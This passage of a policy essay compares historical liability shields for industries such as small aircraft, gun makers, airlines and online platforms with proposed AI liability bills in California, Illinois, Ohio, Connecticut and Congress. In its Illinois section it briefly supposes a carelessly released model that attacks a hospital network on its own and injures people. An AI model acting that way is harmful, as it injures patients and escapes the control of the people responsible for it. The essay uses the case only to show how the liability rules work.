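Businesses that use AI may have a stronger reason to stop than the companies that build it. CSIS warns that, in the worst case, a lack of insurance could halt the spread of AI. It compares AI with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, where insurers withdrew war-risk cover in March 2026 and shipowners found the passage too risky. The comparison is imperfect because Iran was also attacking the strait with missiles, drones and mines. But legal risk for businesses is growing. CSIS cites figures from the insurance startup Testudo showing that American lawsuits related to generative AI increased almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

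A hospital might save $500,000 a year by using an AI system but face a 1 percent yearly chance of a $30 million claim. The expected liability is $300,000 a year, so the system is worth having on average. But if the hospital has no insurance and only $20 million in reserves, it may still reject it, because one claim could force the hospital to close. Many such refusals would slow the spread of AI even if no one threatened to leave.

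Protecting the developer from liability would not solve this problem, because the injured patient could still sue the hospital and would have more reason to do so. The hospital needs affordable insurance, a limit on its own liability or a promise from the developer to pay such claims. Developers could offer that promise themselves, as they already do for some copyright claims. The danger that customers will leave therefore supports helping deployers much more strongly than it supports protecting developers from lawsuits by people their models injure.

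Small and open-weight developers resemble the nuclear parts makers of 1975, who faced enormous claims over products that earned them little. During the SB 1047 debate, Meta warned that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. The warning was plausible because these models earn too little to justify much legal risk. If developers stopped releasing them, researchers and small businesses that run them on their own computers would lose a cheap alternative to the large developers.

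The nuclear industry could not finish a reactor if the only supplier of a part refused to make it. Few AI customers depend on one small developer in that way, and copies of existing open-weight models would remain available after their developer quit. Congress could also protect small developers without protecting OpenAI or Google. California's SB 1047 would have excluded most startups through its $100 million training-cost threshold. The risk that a small developer might fail does not make a large company's threat to leave more credible.

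The argument that appeals most in Washington is that China would gain. At a September 2025 hearing, Representative Darrell Issa said that the United States would lose its edge unless it innovated ten times faster than it regulated and stayed months or years ahead of China. He feared that conflicting state laws would slow companies' release of new technology (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). The concern is reasonable because even a short delay could hurt the United States if a rival is making progress.

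Issa's complaint, though, was about differing state rules, and a single national standard could address it without reducing what victims can claim. Representative Hank Johnson, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, warned that a law overriding state AI rules could also eliminate ordinary negligence and product claims unless Congress expressly preserved them. He argued that those claims set a minimum standard of care and prevent a race to the bottom.

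Liability puts American developers at one disadvantage against Chinese competitors. An American victim can sue a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, but would struggle to collect damages if the developer had no assets there. However, a business that downloads a free Chinese model may have nobody else to share the blame with, which gives it a reason to prefer an American supplier that can pay. The overall effect on competition is uncertain. China would gain much from American developers' liability only if they left or slowed down substantially, and the large ones earn too much to leave over claims of the size they have faced so far.

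### Why a slowdown is a weak threat

Many people want AI development to slow down, whereas few people in the 1980s wanted children to receive their vaccines later. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow progress, with the government helping to coordinate and enforce safety standards. Altman made a similar argument in an interview with Fortune, Pringle reports. The senators negotiating an AI bill that month considered letting the government block unsafe releases.

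A company cannot gain much by threatening to do something that its own chief executive and many officials and researchers already recommend. Bessent has also told companies they are free to do it.

The effect on the public's loss, H, depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. Suppose a year's delay would cost the public $60 billion in lost benefits. If it cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, it would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, leaving the public $40 billion better off. If it cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm and leave the public $50 billion worse off. Officials who share Amodei's concerns may welcome the delay, while those who share Issa's may pay to avoid it.

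A delay by one company also differs from the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants. If Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google continued, the risk might hardly fall, and the public would lose little because the rivals' models would still be available. Anthropic would lose customers, so a developer acting alone would suffer most from its own threat.

A more basic reason not to give a company protection to keep it operating is that liability is supposed to discourage activities that do more harm than good. If a developer would stop because its expected damages exceeded its profits, stopping might be the right result. Vaccines were different because a vaccinated child also protects other children, who pay nothing for the benefit. The manufacturer's profit understated the vaccine's value to society, so the country could lose from an exit that made sense for the company. Some AI work, such as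 medical research or repairs to widely used software, also benefits people who don't pay for it. The government could fund that work directly without shielding everything else the developer sells.

### What developers can offer instead

Developers can bargain without threatening to leave, because they have things the government wants. A concession is worth the most when lawmakers could not get it as quickly or as fully by passing a law.

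Incident data may be the most useful thing developers could offer. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's reporting system, which it calls its cheapest recommendation and the one the others depend on. Insurers would use the data to estimate how often AI systems fail and how much those failures cost. State laws already require reports of some serious incidents, so developers would have to offer more than that, such as reports of near misses and small losses that nobody else would discover.

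The aviation system offers only a modest reward for reporting. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA, which has collected these reports since 1976, can usually avoid a Federal Aviation Administration penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. An injured passenger can still sue. Lawmakers could likewise waive an AI developer's fine if it reports a near miss, while leaving victims' claims intact.

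Developers could also give outside testers early access to their models, including those they use only internally. They already provide some access voluntarily, but they could make it binding for several years. Suppose better testing reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That would be worth $500 million a year to the public. If Congress could not simply require the access, it could reasonably accept a shield that cost less than that. A developer with an unusually capable model would have more to offer, because testers could not learn about its abilities from other developers' models.

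AI developers have less to offer by consenting to audits since the White House accord, in which six companies promised to hire outside auditors without getting a liability shield in return. The companies could still agree to let the government choose the auditor, to publish the findings or to make the promise enforceable in court. Their consent would also spare the government lawsuits over trade secrets and over its power to demand information.

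Since 1966, reactor owners have had to waive most of their legal defenses after a major accident, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. An AI developer could offer the same waiver for defined catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

Political support may be the developers' strongest source of leverage. OpenAI's threat to leave Europe failed within days, but its lobbying went better. Time magazine reported that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the version of the AI Act that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

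Companies and their executives also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. Developers can offer to help pass a bill, or threaten to help defeat it, without giving up any customers. They have less influence when they oppose each other. A promise to stop opposing a safety law is also a poor reason to reduce what injured people can recover.

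## Have other industries won liability protection without these conditions?

Industries that met few of the five conditions have won liability protection through political support. *Removing Torts* (Grey, 2025) cites an incomplete Congressional Research Service list of thirteen federal laws that shield businesses or individuals from ordinary injury claims. Seven federal laws from 1988 to 2005 help test whether an industry needs the conditions.

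### Small aircraft

Makers of small aircraft faced much the same trouble as vaccine makers. Their sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994, according to *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005). Small planes last for decades, and crash victims could sue the manufacturer however old the plane was. Beech, one of the three main manufacturers, studied 203 crashes over four years. Investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacturing, but Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

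Liability for old planes made new ones more expensive. The industry spent $210 million on claims and legal defense in 1986, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office. That would be less than $12,000 per plane if spread over 18,000 new planes, but it comes to $84,000 per plane over 2,500, the approximate number sold in 1985 according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). Manufacturers gave similar figures at the time.

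Insurers also pulled back. By 1987 Piper was covering all its own losses, and Cessna was covering the first $50 million of its losses each year. Cessna had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, which spared it claims over new planes, but it still spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits over old ones.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits over planes and parts more than 18 years old. If a plane delivered in 1976 crashed in 1996, the pilot's family could not sue over the original design, but they could sue over a faulty replacement fuel pump installed in 1990. Someone hurt on the ground could sue over any part. The family could also sue over any part if the manufacturer had knowingly hidden relevant safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration.

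The manufacturers had unusually strong political support. The machinists' union wanted the factory jobs, several members of Congress were pilots, and the bill had more than 300 sponsors in the House. The industry had also cut a broad 1986 proposal to three pages with one request. The Senate passed the bill 91–8. When the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee blocked it, Representative Dan Glickman gathered 216 of the 218 signatures he needed to bypass him, and the chairman gave way.

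Manufacturers accepted no new safety duty, although the FAA already had to approve their designs. Cessna announced right after the signing that it would build small planes again. Industry sales tripled to 2,816 planes by 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Cessna's chairman had called lawsuits the sole reason for closing its production lines, but GAO's experts also blamed recessions, the cost of flying and a glut of used planes.

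### Gun makers

Gun makers had a weaker case for liability protection. From 1998 more than 30 cities and counties sued them over the costs of gun crime, and Chicago alone asked for $433 million. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson promised the Clinton administration safety locks and stricter rules for its dealers, and in return the administration and several cities agreed to drop or forgo lawsuits. Gun owners boycotted the company. Its British parent, which had paid more than $110 million for it in 1987, sold it in 2001 for $15 million.

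Congress later protected the whole gun industry on much easier terms. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The act's main new safety requirement was to supply a lock or similar device with each handgun. No federal agency can set general safety standards for gun design.

Gun makers also still had insurance. In 2022 Remington's insurers paid $73 million to families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting, who had sued under the 2005 law's exception for unlawful marketing. The Defense Department supported the law because the military buys from gun makers, but the National Rifle Association's influence explains the law's passage better than military need does.

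### Airlines and insurers after September 11

Congress moved fastest for the airlines. On September 22, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law that capped the airlines' liability for the September 11 attacks at their existing insurance coverage, about $6 billion for the four planes. Insurers were meanwhile cutting airlines' coverage for terrorism damage on the ground to $50 million.

The same law created a taxpayer-financed compensation fund, which paid about $7 billion to some 5,500 injured people and bereaved families. Those who accepted gave up the right to sue the airlines. The airlines took on no new safety duty in exchange. Congress dealt with airport security in a separate law two months later, mostly by giving the work to a new federal agency.

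The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. Lenders hesitated to finance large buildings without that cover. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares very large losses. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums on the relevant policies, and an attack costs it $700 million. Under the current terms, the insurer bears the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the remaining $400 million.

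The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) is mainly a backstop for insurers. It limits what insurers owe their customers if total losses pass $100 billion in a year, but it does not stop victims from suing a company whose carelessness let an attack succeed.

### Products that the government checks

A separate law, the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (SAFETY Act), protects companies that sell anti-terrorism products, such as baggage scanners or security software. The seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which considers whether the product is useful, whether possible claims are extremely large or impossible to quantify, and whether the seller would probably withhold the product without protection. A threat to withhold the product can therefore support the application.

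An approved seller must carry insurance, but only as much as it can buy without unreasonably raising the product's price. The required amount is also the most it can owe after a terrorist attack. If the department requires $100 million of insurance and an attack does $1 billion of damage, victims can collect at most $100 million from the seller, and the Act provides no fund for the rest.

To get stronger protection, called certification, the seller must supply safety and hazard analyses, and the department reviews the design. Courts must then presume that the seller has the same defense as a military contractor, so the seller normally owes nothing unless it deceived the department.

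The program started slowly. Final rules came out only in 2006, and the Federal Bar Association (2008) called the department's record "uneven at best". No court had tested the protections by late 2015 (Inside Government Contracts, *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies*, 2015). The casino company MGM Resorts invoked them after a gunman fired on a concert from its Las Vegas hotel in 2017, but settled with the victims for $800 million before a court ruled on them.

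Space launch companies accepted stricter terms. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the government took most commercial satellites off the shuttle and wanted private rockets to carry them. The companies feared claims beyond what they could insure, and Europe's subsidized Ariane rocket was competing for their customers.

Since 1988, a company launching a rocket has needed a federal licence and enough insurance to cover the "maximum probable loss" from each launch, up to $500 million for claims by the public. Officials calculate that loss from the rocket and its route, leaving out public losses with less than a one in ten million chance. If claims exceed the insurance, the government can pay up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, but Congress has to approve the money. Suppose a company required to have $100 million of insurance launches a rocket that crashes into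 a town and does $800 million of damage. Its insurers would pay $100 million, and Congress would decide whether to pay the other $700 million.

### Online platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 grew out of a lawsuit against Prodigy, an early online service. A user had posted a message accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy was responsible for the message as a publisher, partly because it removed other messages that broke its rules. Under that ruling, a service that removed nothing would have been safer from lawsuits.

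Under Section 230, a person defamed in a post can sue the user who wrote it but usually not the platform. Congress required nothing of platforms in return, such as buying insurance, accepting a regulator or taking down dangerous posts.

Of the five conditions, thin margins came closest to holding. Prodigy carried about 60,000 messages a day. Each earned almost nothing, but any of them could lead to an enormous claim. Congress also declared a national policy of promoting the internet, but it did not commit the government to keeping any service available.

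### What the seven shields have in common

| Industry and year | Protection | What the industry gave | Conditions that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space launch, 1988 | Government may pay claims above the required insurance | Licence, safety checks and insurance | All five, at least in part |
| Small aircraft, 1994 | No suits over most planes and parts after 18 years | No new duty | Thin margins, regulator, known cost of claims; insurer refusal in part |
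| Online platforms, 1996 | No liability for most user posts | Nothing | Thin margins and public need, both in part |
| Airlines, 2001 | Liability for the attacks capped at existing insurance | Nothing; taxpayers compensated victims | All except a quantified worst case |
| Anti-terrorism technology, 2002 | Liability capped at required insurance, or a near-complete defense | Government review and insurance | Public need, regulator; insurer refusal in part |
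| Terrorism insurance, 2002 | Government shares large losses | Duty to offer cover | Insurer refusal, public need, regulator |
| Gun makers, 2005 | No suits over most crimes with guns | Locks with handguns | Thin margins and public need, both in part |

No condition held fully in every case, so an industry can win protection without meeting all five. A quantified worst case was the least common condition. In the SAFETY Act, Congress even treated an unquantifiable risk as a reason to protect the seller. It could still cap liability because it based the cap on the amount of available insurance, as it had for reactors in 1957.

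The conditions predict what the public receives in return better than they predict whether an industry wins protection. Launch companies and SAFETY Act sellers accepted real safety checks, and both needed approval from an agency that could refuse it. Online platforms had no such agency and accepted no duties. But aircraft makers and airlines had a strong regulator and still gave nothing new in return, so a regulator makes a bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. The aircraft, platform and airline protections were not liability bargains, and the gun law barely qualifies as one.

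These seven industries all won protection, but others tried and failed. In June 1997 cigarette companies offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. In return they wanted a ban on class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many people at once, and a yearly limit on damages. Senators increased the payment and removed most of the protection. The companies then withdrew their support, and the Senate bill failed in June 1998. Tobacco companies had money, lobbyists and a detailed offer, but hardly anyone thought the country needed a secure supply of cigarettes.

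### Did innovation need limited liability?

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the White House, argues that innovative American industries have very often had limited exposure to lawsuits. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a February 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, his examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media. The most important example is software, whose makers disclaim liability in their contracts. People who were physically injured have also struggled to prove that software was to blame. Ball fears that courts will end this protection and that the growth it allowed could stop.

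His list of protected industries includes only successes. Nuclear power received liability protection in 1957, but American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. He also calls SpaceX's protection a "waiver", which understates what launch companies owe. They and their customers waive claims against each other, but third parties injured by a rocket can still sue.

Other industries grew while fully liable. In 1916 New York's highest court ruled in *MacPherson v. Buick* that a driver who had bought a car from a dealer could win damages from the manufacturer for carelessness. American vehicle production rose from 1.6 million that year to 5.3 million in 1929. Carmakers had some protection in practice, because drivers and their insurers paid for most accidents. The 1994 aircraft law gave makers of large passenger jets no protection, and they kept growing. Merck agreed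 in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion over its painkiller Vioxx and remained one of the world's largest drug companies. Frontier AI developers have also grown extremely fast without liability protection.

The small-aircraft industry is the best evidence for Ball's side, because lawsuits helped stop production and Cessna resumed it once Congress limited such suits. But Cessna was covering liability for decades of old planes out of shrinking sales. AI developers replace their models every few months and can withdraw old ones unless they have published the weights.

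Software is harder to judge because nobody knows how it would have developed under ordinary product liability. Legal costs alone can bankrupt a small company. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Daphne Keller of Stanford gave the example of Veoh, a YouTube rival that won its case but went bankrupt in the process, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. Veoh's case concerned copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, but it still illustrates the burden of legal costs. That burden is a stronger argument for cheaper and faster trials, or help for small firms, than for protecting the largest developers.

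Ball suggests either limiting liability for AI in exchange for regulation or agreed safety standards, or letting AI companies and their customers divide the risk by contract. He does not propose complete immunity. A reader replied that the hardest cases involve harm to someone who has no contract with the developer, as in the Hugging Face breach.

### Which route is open to AI developers?

A national emergency could bring protection quickly, but AI developers might get less sympathy than the airlines did. Hijackers had attacked the airlines as well as their passengers. If a developer's model caused a disaster, lawmakers would probably ask why the company had built or released it. A terrorist attack that used AI would be a closer parallel, especially if insurers then cancelled developers' cover.

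The AI industry is already too large to ask for liability protection as a newcomer. Carson (2026) told senators in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* that when Congress passed Section 230, only 7 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist.

Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also used Section 230 as a warning. He argued that the first law to decide who governs a new industry is often the last major one, because the industry grows powerful enough to resist change. In 1997 a federal appeals court extended Section 230's protection to platforms that knew about a harmful post and left it up. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that similar immunity for AI companies would repeat the mistake "at a far larger scale".

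Some senators have acted on that view. In 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023). Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, later proposed to classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

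Not everyone draws this lesson. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* argues that the 2023 bill could stop a digital revolution before it starts. At a hearing on AI agents in September 2026, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

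Senators who dislike Section 230 also struggle to replace it. At the March hearing, members of both parties largely rejected repeal, and Congress had not amended the law for nearly eight years. The courts acted sooner. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued, so platforms may have to spend more on cases they eventually win (Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*). Lawmakers who remember how hard Section 230 was to change could refuse AI developers similar protection, or give it an expiry date like that of SAFETY Act approvals, which normally last five years, according to DHS.

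Political influence is a more realistic route. Large technology companies spent $61.5 million on lobbying in 2024, according to figures Medill cites. But the aircraft makers also had a union that wanted their factories open, whereas many unions fear AI will destroy jobs. Companies may find it easier to narrow new rules than to win immunity from lawsuits. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their main products.

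Government vetting is the route to liability protection most likely to give the public something in return, and some AI proposals copy the SAFETY Act, which uses it. A developer could already apply under that Act for an AI tool built to detect terrorist plots. A general chatbot would not qualify, and even an approved tool would be protected only from claims arising from acts of terrorism. Extending this approach to frontier models would require a new law and an agency able to evaluate them.

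## What have AI developers asked for, and what have governments answered?

California legislators considered a law of this kind in 2025, under which private certifiers would have done most of the vetting. Since then, lawmakers in Washington, Ohio, Connecticut and Illinois have proposed other ways to trade legal protection for safety checks or published information. Few of these proposals began as a request from a frontier developer.

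### California: certification in exchange for immunity

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The March 2025 version would have given a company sued over an injury or property damage a complete defense if the AI was certified at the time, unless the company's misconduct was intentional. The defense would have covered businesses that used the AI as well as its developer, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and a pedestrian is killed. The family could not have held either the company or the developer liable.

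In return, developers would have had to show a certifier that they took "heightened care" and followed best practices. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier, could not have changed a certifier's plan, and would have relied on each certifier to audit its own independence. The committee feared that certifiers would lower their standards to win clients and doubted that the attorney general could oversee them.

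Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it, although it offered companies near-total immunity. The Chamber complained of vague terms, and both groups said industry would have too little say in the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, opposed the immunity. It argued that courts could already count a good certificate in a company's favor, and that victims should not lose their claims because a certifier had set poor standards.

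In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the victim produced evidence that it had not. By summer 2026 the bill had become a plan for a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists neither a defense nor a presumption among the bill's provisions. AI safety groups supported that version, and technology trade associations opposed it.

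SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a voluntary system of independent assessments that starts on January 1, and lists no legal protection for companies that take part. The Senate committee had suggested in 2025 that gaining the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for taking part.

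### The RISE Act: shifting claims to professionals

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It covers AI that licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, use in their work. A developer that published its product's specifications would be immune from lawsuits over the product's errors in that setting, unless it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. PYMNTS reported that Lummis denied this was "blanket immunity" and said that professionals were ultimately responsible for their own advice and decisions.

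The RISE Act resembles channeling because it directs claims to the professional. But under Price-Anderson, the victims of a reactor accident can collect from a large fund, while a patient would depend on the doctor's insurance. Suppose an AI system recommends a dangerous dose and the patient suffers $5 million of harm. If the doctor was careless and has $1 million of insurance, the patient may never collect the other $4 million. If the doctor checked the dose with reasonable care and could not have spotted the error, the doctor was not negligent, and the patient may get nothing from anyone.

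The trade is more reasonable where a professional can easily catch mistakes, as when a lawyer checks whether an AI system has cited a real case. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Ohio and Connecticut: what a safety check is worth in court

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, is more generous to companies than California's amended bill was. The attorney general would license IVOs like those in the FRONTIER Act, but companies would not have to use one. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have courts presume that a verified company was not liable for an injury if it came from a risk that the IVO was licensed to check and had checked.

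To overcome the presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct that caused the injury. Such misconduct would include recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a correction the IVO had ordered, but not ordinary carelessness. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission notes that the presumption would protect deployers as well as developers, though it expects the bill to affect very few cases at first. In May 2026 the bill was still in an Ohio House committee.

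An early version of Connecticut's SB 5 included a safe harbor that would have given businesses that use AI some protection from the state's data privacy and unfair trade laws, according to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The state senate removed the safe harbor and added a pilot program for IVOs. The pilot will run from July 2027 to June 2030, and the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that Governor Ned Lamont has signed the bill.

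Companies get very little legal protection from the pilot. If someone sues over an injury or property damage, the company can tell the court that an IVO had verified its model against that risk. It loses even this right if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. If the attorney general or a state agency brings the case, the company can't use the verification at all, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). CBIA, the state's main business lobby, complained in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that this was not "a true legal safe harbor".

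An example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose an IVO has verified a hospital's AI system against dosing errors. The developer later carelessly skips a routine test, and the system injures a patient.

- Under California's bill of March 2025, the patient would lose, because the developer's carelessness was not intentional.
- Under California's amended version, proof of the skipped test could overcome the presumption, and the patient could win.
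- In Ohio, the patient would lose unless the developer had been reckless, or had broken a promise to the IVO by skipping the test.
- In Connecticut, the jury could hear about both the verification and the skipped test, and decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

Connecticut's rule is close to what California's trial lawyers said the law already allowed. A company therefore has little legal reason to pay for verification in Connecticut, unless juries give unusual weight to an IVO's favorable opinion.

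### Illinois: a shield for catastrophes

The most important test came in Illinois, where OpenAI openly backed a bill to shield frontier developers from liability. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. It covered any developer that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing.

The shield in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) applied only to "critical harms". A frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a model's bad advice had led doctors to injure 200 patients,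 they could still have sued the developer, because the doctors had made the decisions.

For critical harms, a developer would have owed nothing unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return it had to publish two documents:

- **A safety and security protocol,** which the developer had to follow before releasing the model. It had to summarize the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and plans for monitoring the model. It also had to say whether outsiders would assess the model, but the developer did not have to hire any.
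- **A transparency report,** due when the developer released the model, summarizing the test results and what the developer had done about any risks.

The developer could black out trade secrets in both documents, and no official had to approve either one. A developer could skip them for a new model if it expected no material difference in abilities or risks from a model it had already assessed. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety code or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had already signed the EU code, so the bill would have required little new from it.

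Under the shield, a developer could owe less for causing more harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that attacks a hospital network on its own and seriously injures 99 people, and courts award each of them $5 million. The developer owes $495 million. If the attack seriously injures one more person, the developer owes nothing. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, the nuclear industry pays for losses up to a ceiling and is protected only above it.

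SB 3444 would have protected developers less than it appears, because courts usually apply the law of the state where an injury happened. Illinois has about 4 percent of the US population, so if a $2 billion loss fell evenly across the country, about $80 million would fall there, and victims elsewhere could still sue under their own states' laws. The shield would also have ended if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act, which has no shield for developers, Illinois's shield would probably have ended.

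The bill may have mattered more to OpenAI as a model for Congress. The company said it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It also said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land called this a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

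Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, said a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Opposing SB 3444 fitted Anthropic's reputation for safety, and the company gave up little by doing so because the bill was unlikely to pass, according to experts who spoke to Munis.

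Two legal scholars criticized the trade itself. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law often ignores a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped state lawmakers write bills to increase developers' liability, called the trade "pretty indefensible".

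The Illinois Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI later backed away from the bill. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires annual audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private citizens cannot sue a developer for breaking this law. They can still bring ordinary injury claims. Developers therefore face a stricter duty than SB 3444 would have imposed, without its liability shield.

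### What did the labs ask Washington for?

The Trump administration rejected a liability shield in September 2026, although it is unclear who had asked for one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI labs had warned of a 10 percent chance of extinction and also wanted the government to take the liability "off of our hands". Pringle reported that he called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

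In the remarks Pringle quotes, Bessent named no company or proposal. The 10 percent figure came from one Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Sam Altman made similar remarks that month, but in Pringle's account neither asked for protection from lawsuits by injured people. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is much better evidence that a lab wanted such protection, but it came five months earlier and concerned a state bill.

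Bessent may have been thinking of antitrust law. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, they could face claims that they had illegally restricted competition. An antitrust waiver would let them make such an agreement. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of the idea. He had reason to be, because companies could also use a joint slowdown to keep prices high or hold back smaller rivals.

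An antitrust waiver and a liability shield are separate requests, and an official who refuses one has not answered the other. A waiver would not protect a developer from injury claims. If three developers agreed to a six-month delay and one of their existing models then shut down a hospital, the hospital could still sue that model's developer for its full losses. A liability shield would block the hospital's claim but leave the agreement open to antitrust challenge.

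### Lawsuits instead of new rules

Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. In a social media post that Pringle quotes, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

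Relying on lawsuits spares the government from writing technical standards that might soon be out of date, but it leaves hard questions to the courts. Eastland found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told her it was legally unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and how much responsibility users share for the instructions they give.

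A victim of the first large AI accident could therefore spend years in court establishing rules that a statute could have set beforehand. The threat of lawsuits also wouldn't help prevent the extinction Bessent mentioned, because no one would be alive to file them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft would have limited what regulators and courts could do to stop a model. Hashim does not mention any protection from lawsuits for damages.

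Outside evaluators would assess developers' models for catastrophic risk, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counted as a safe model.

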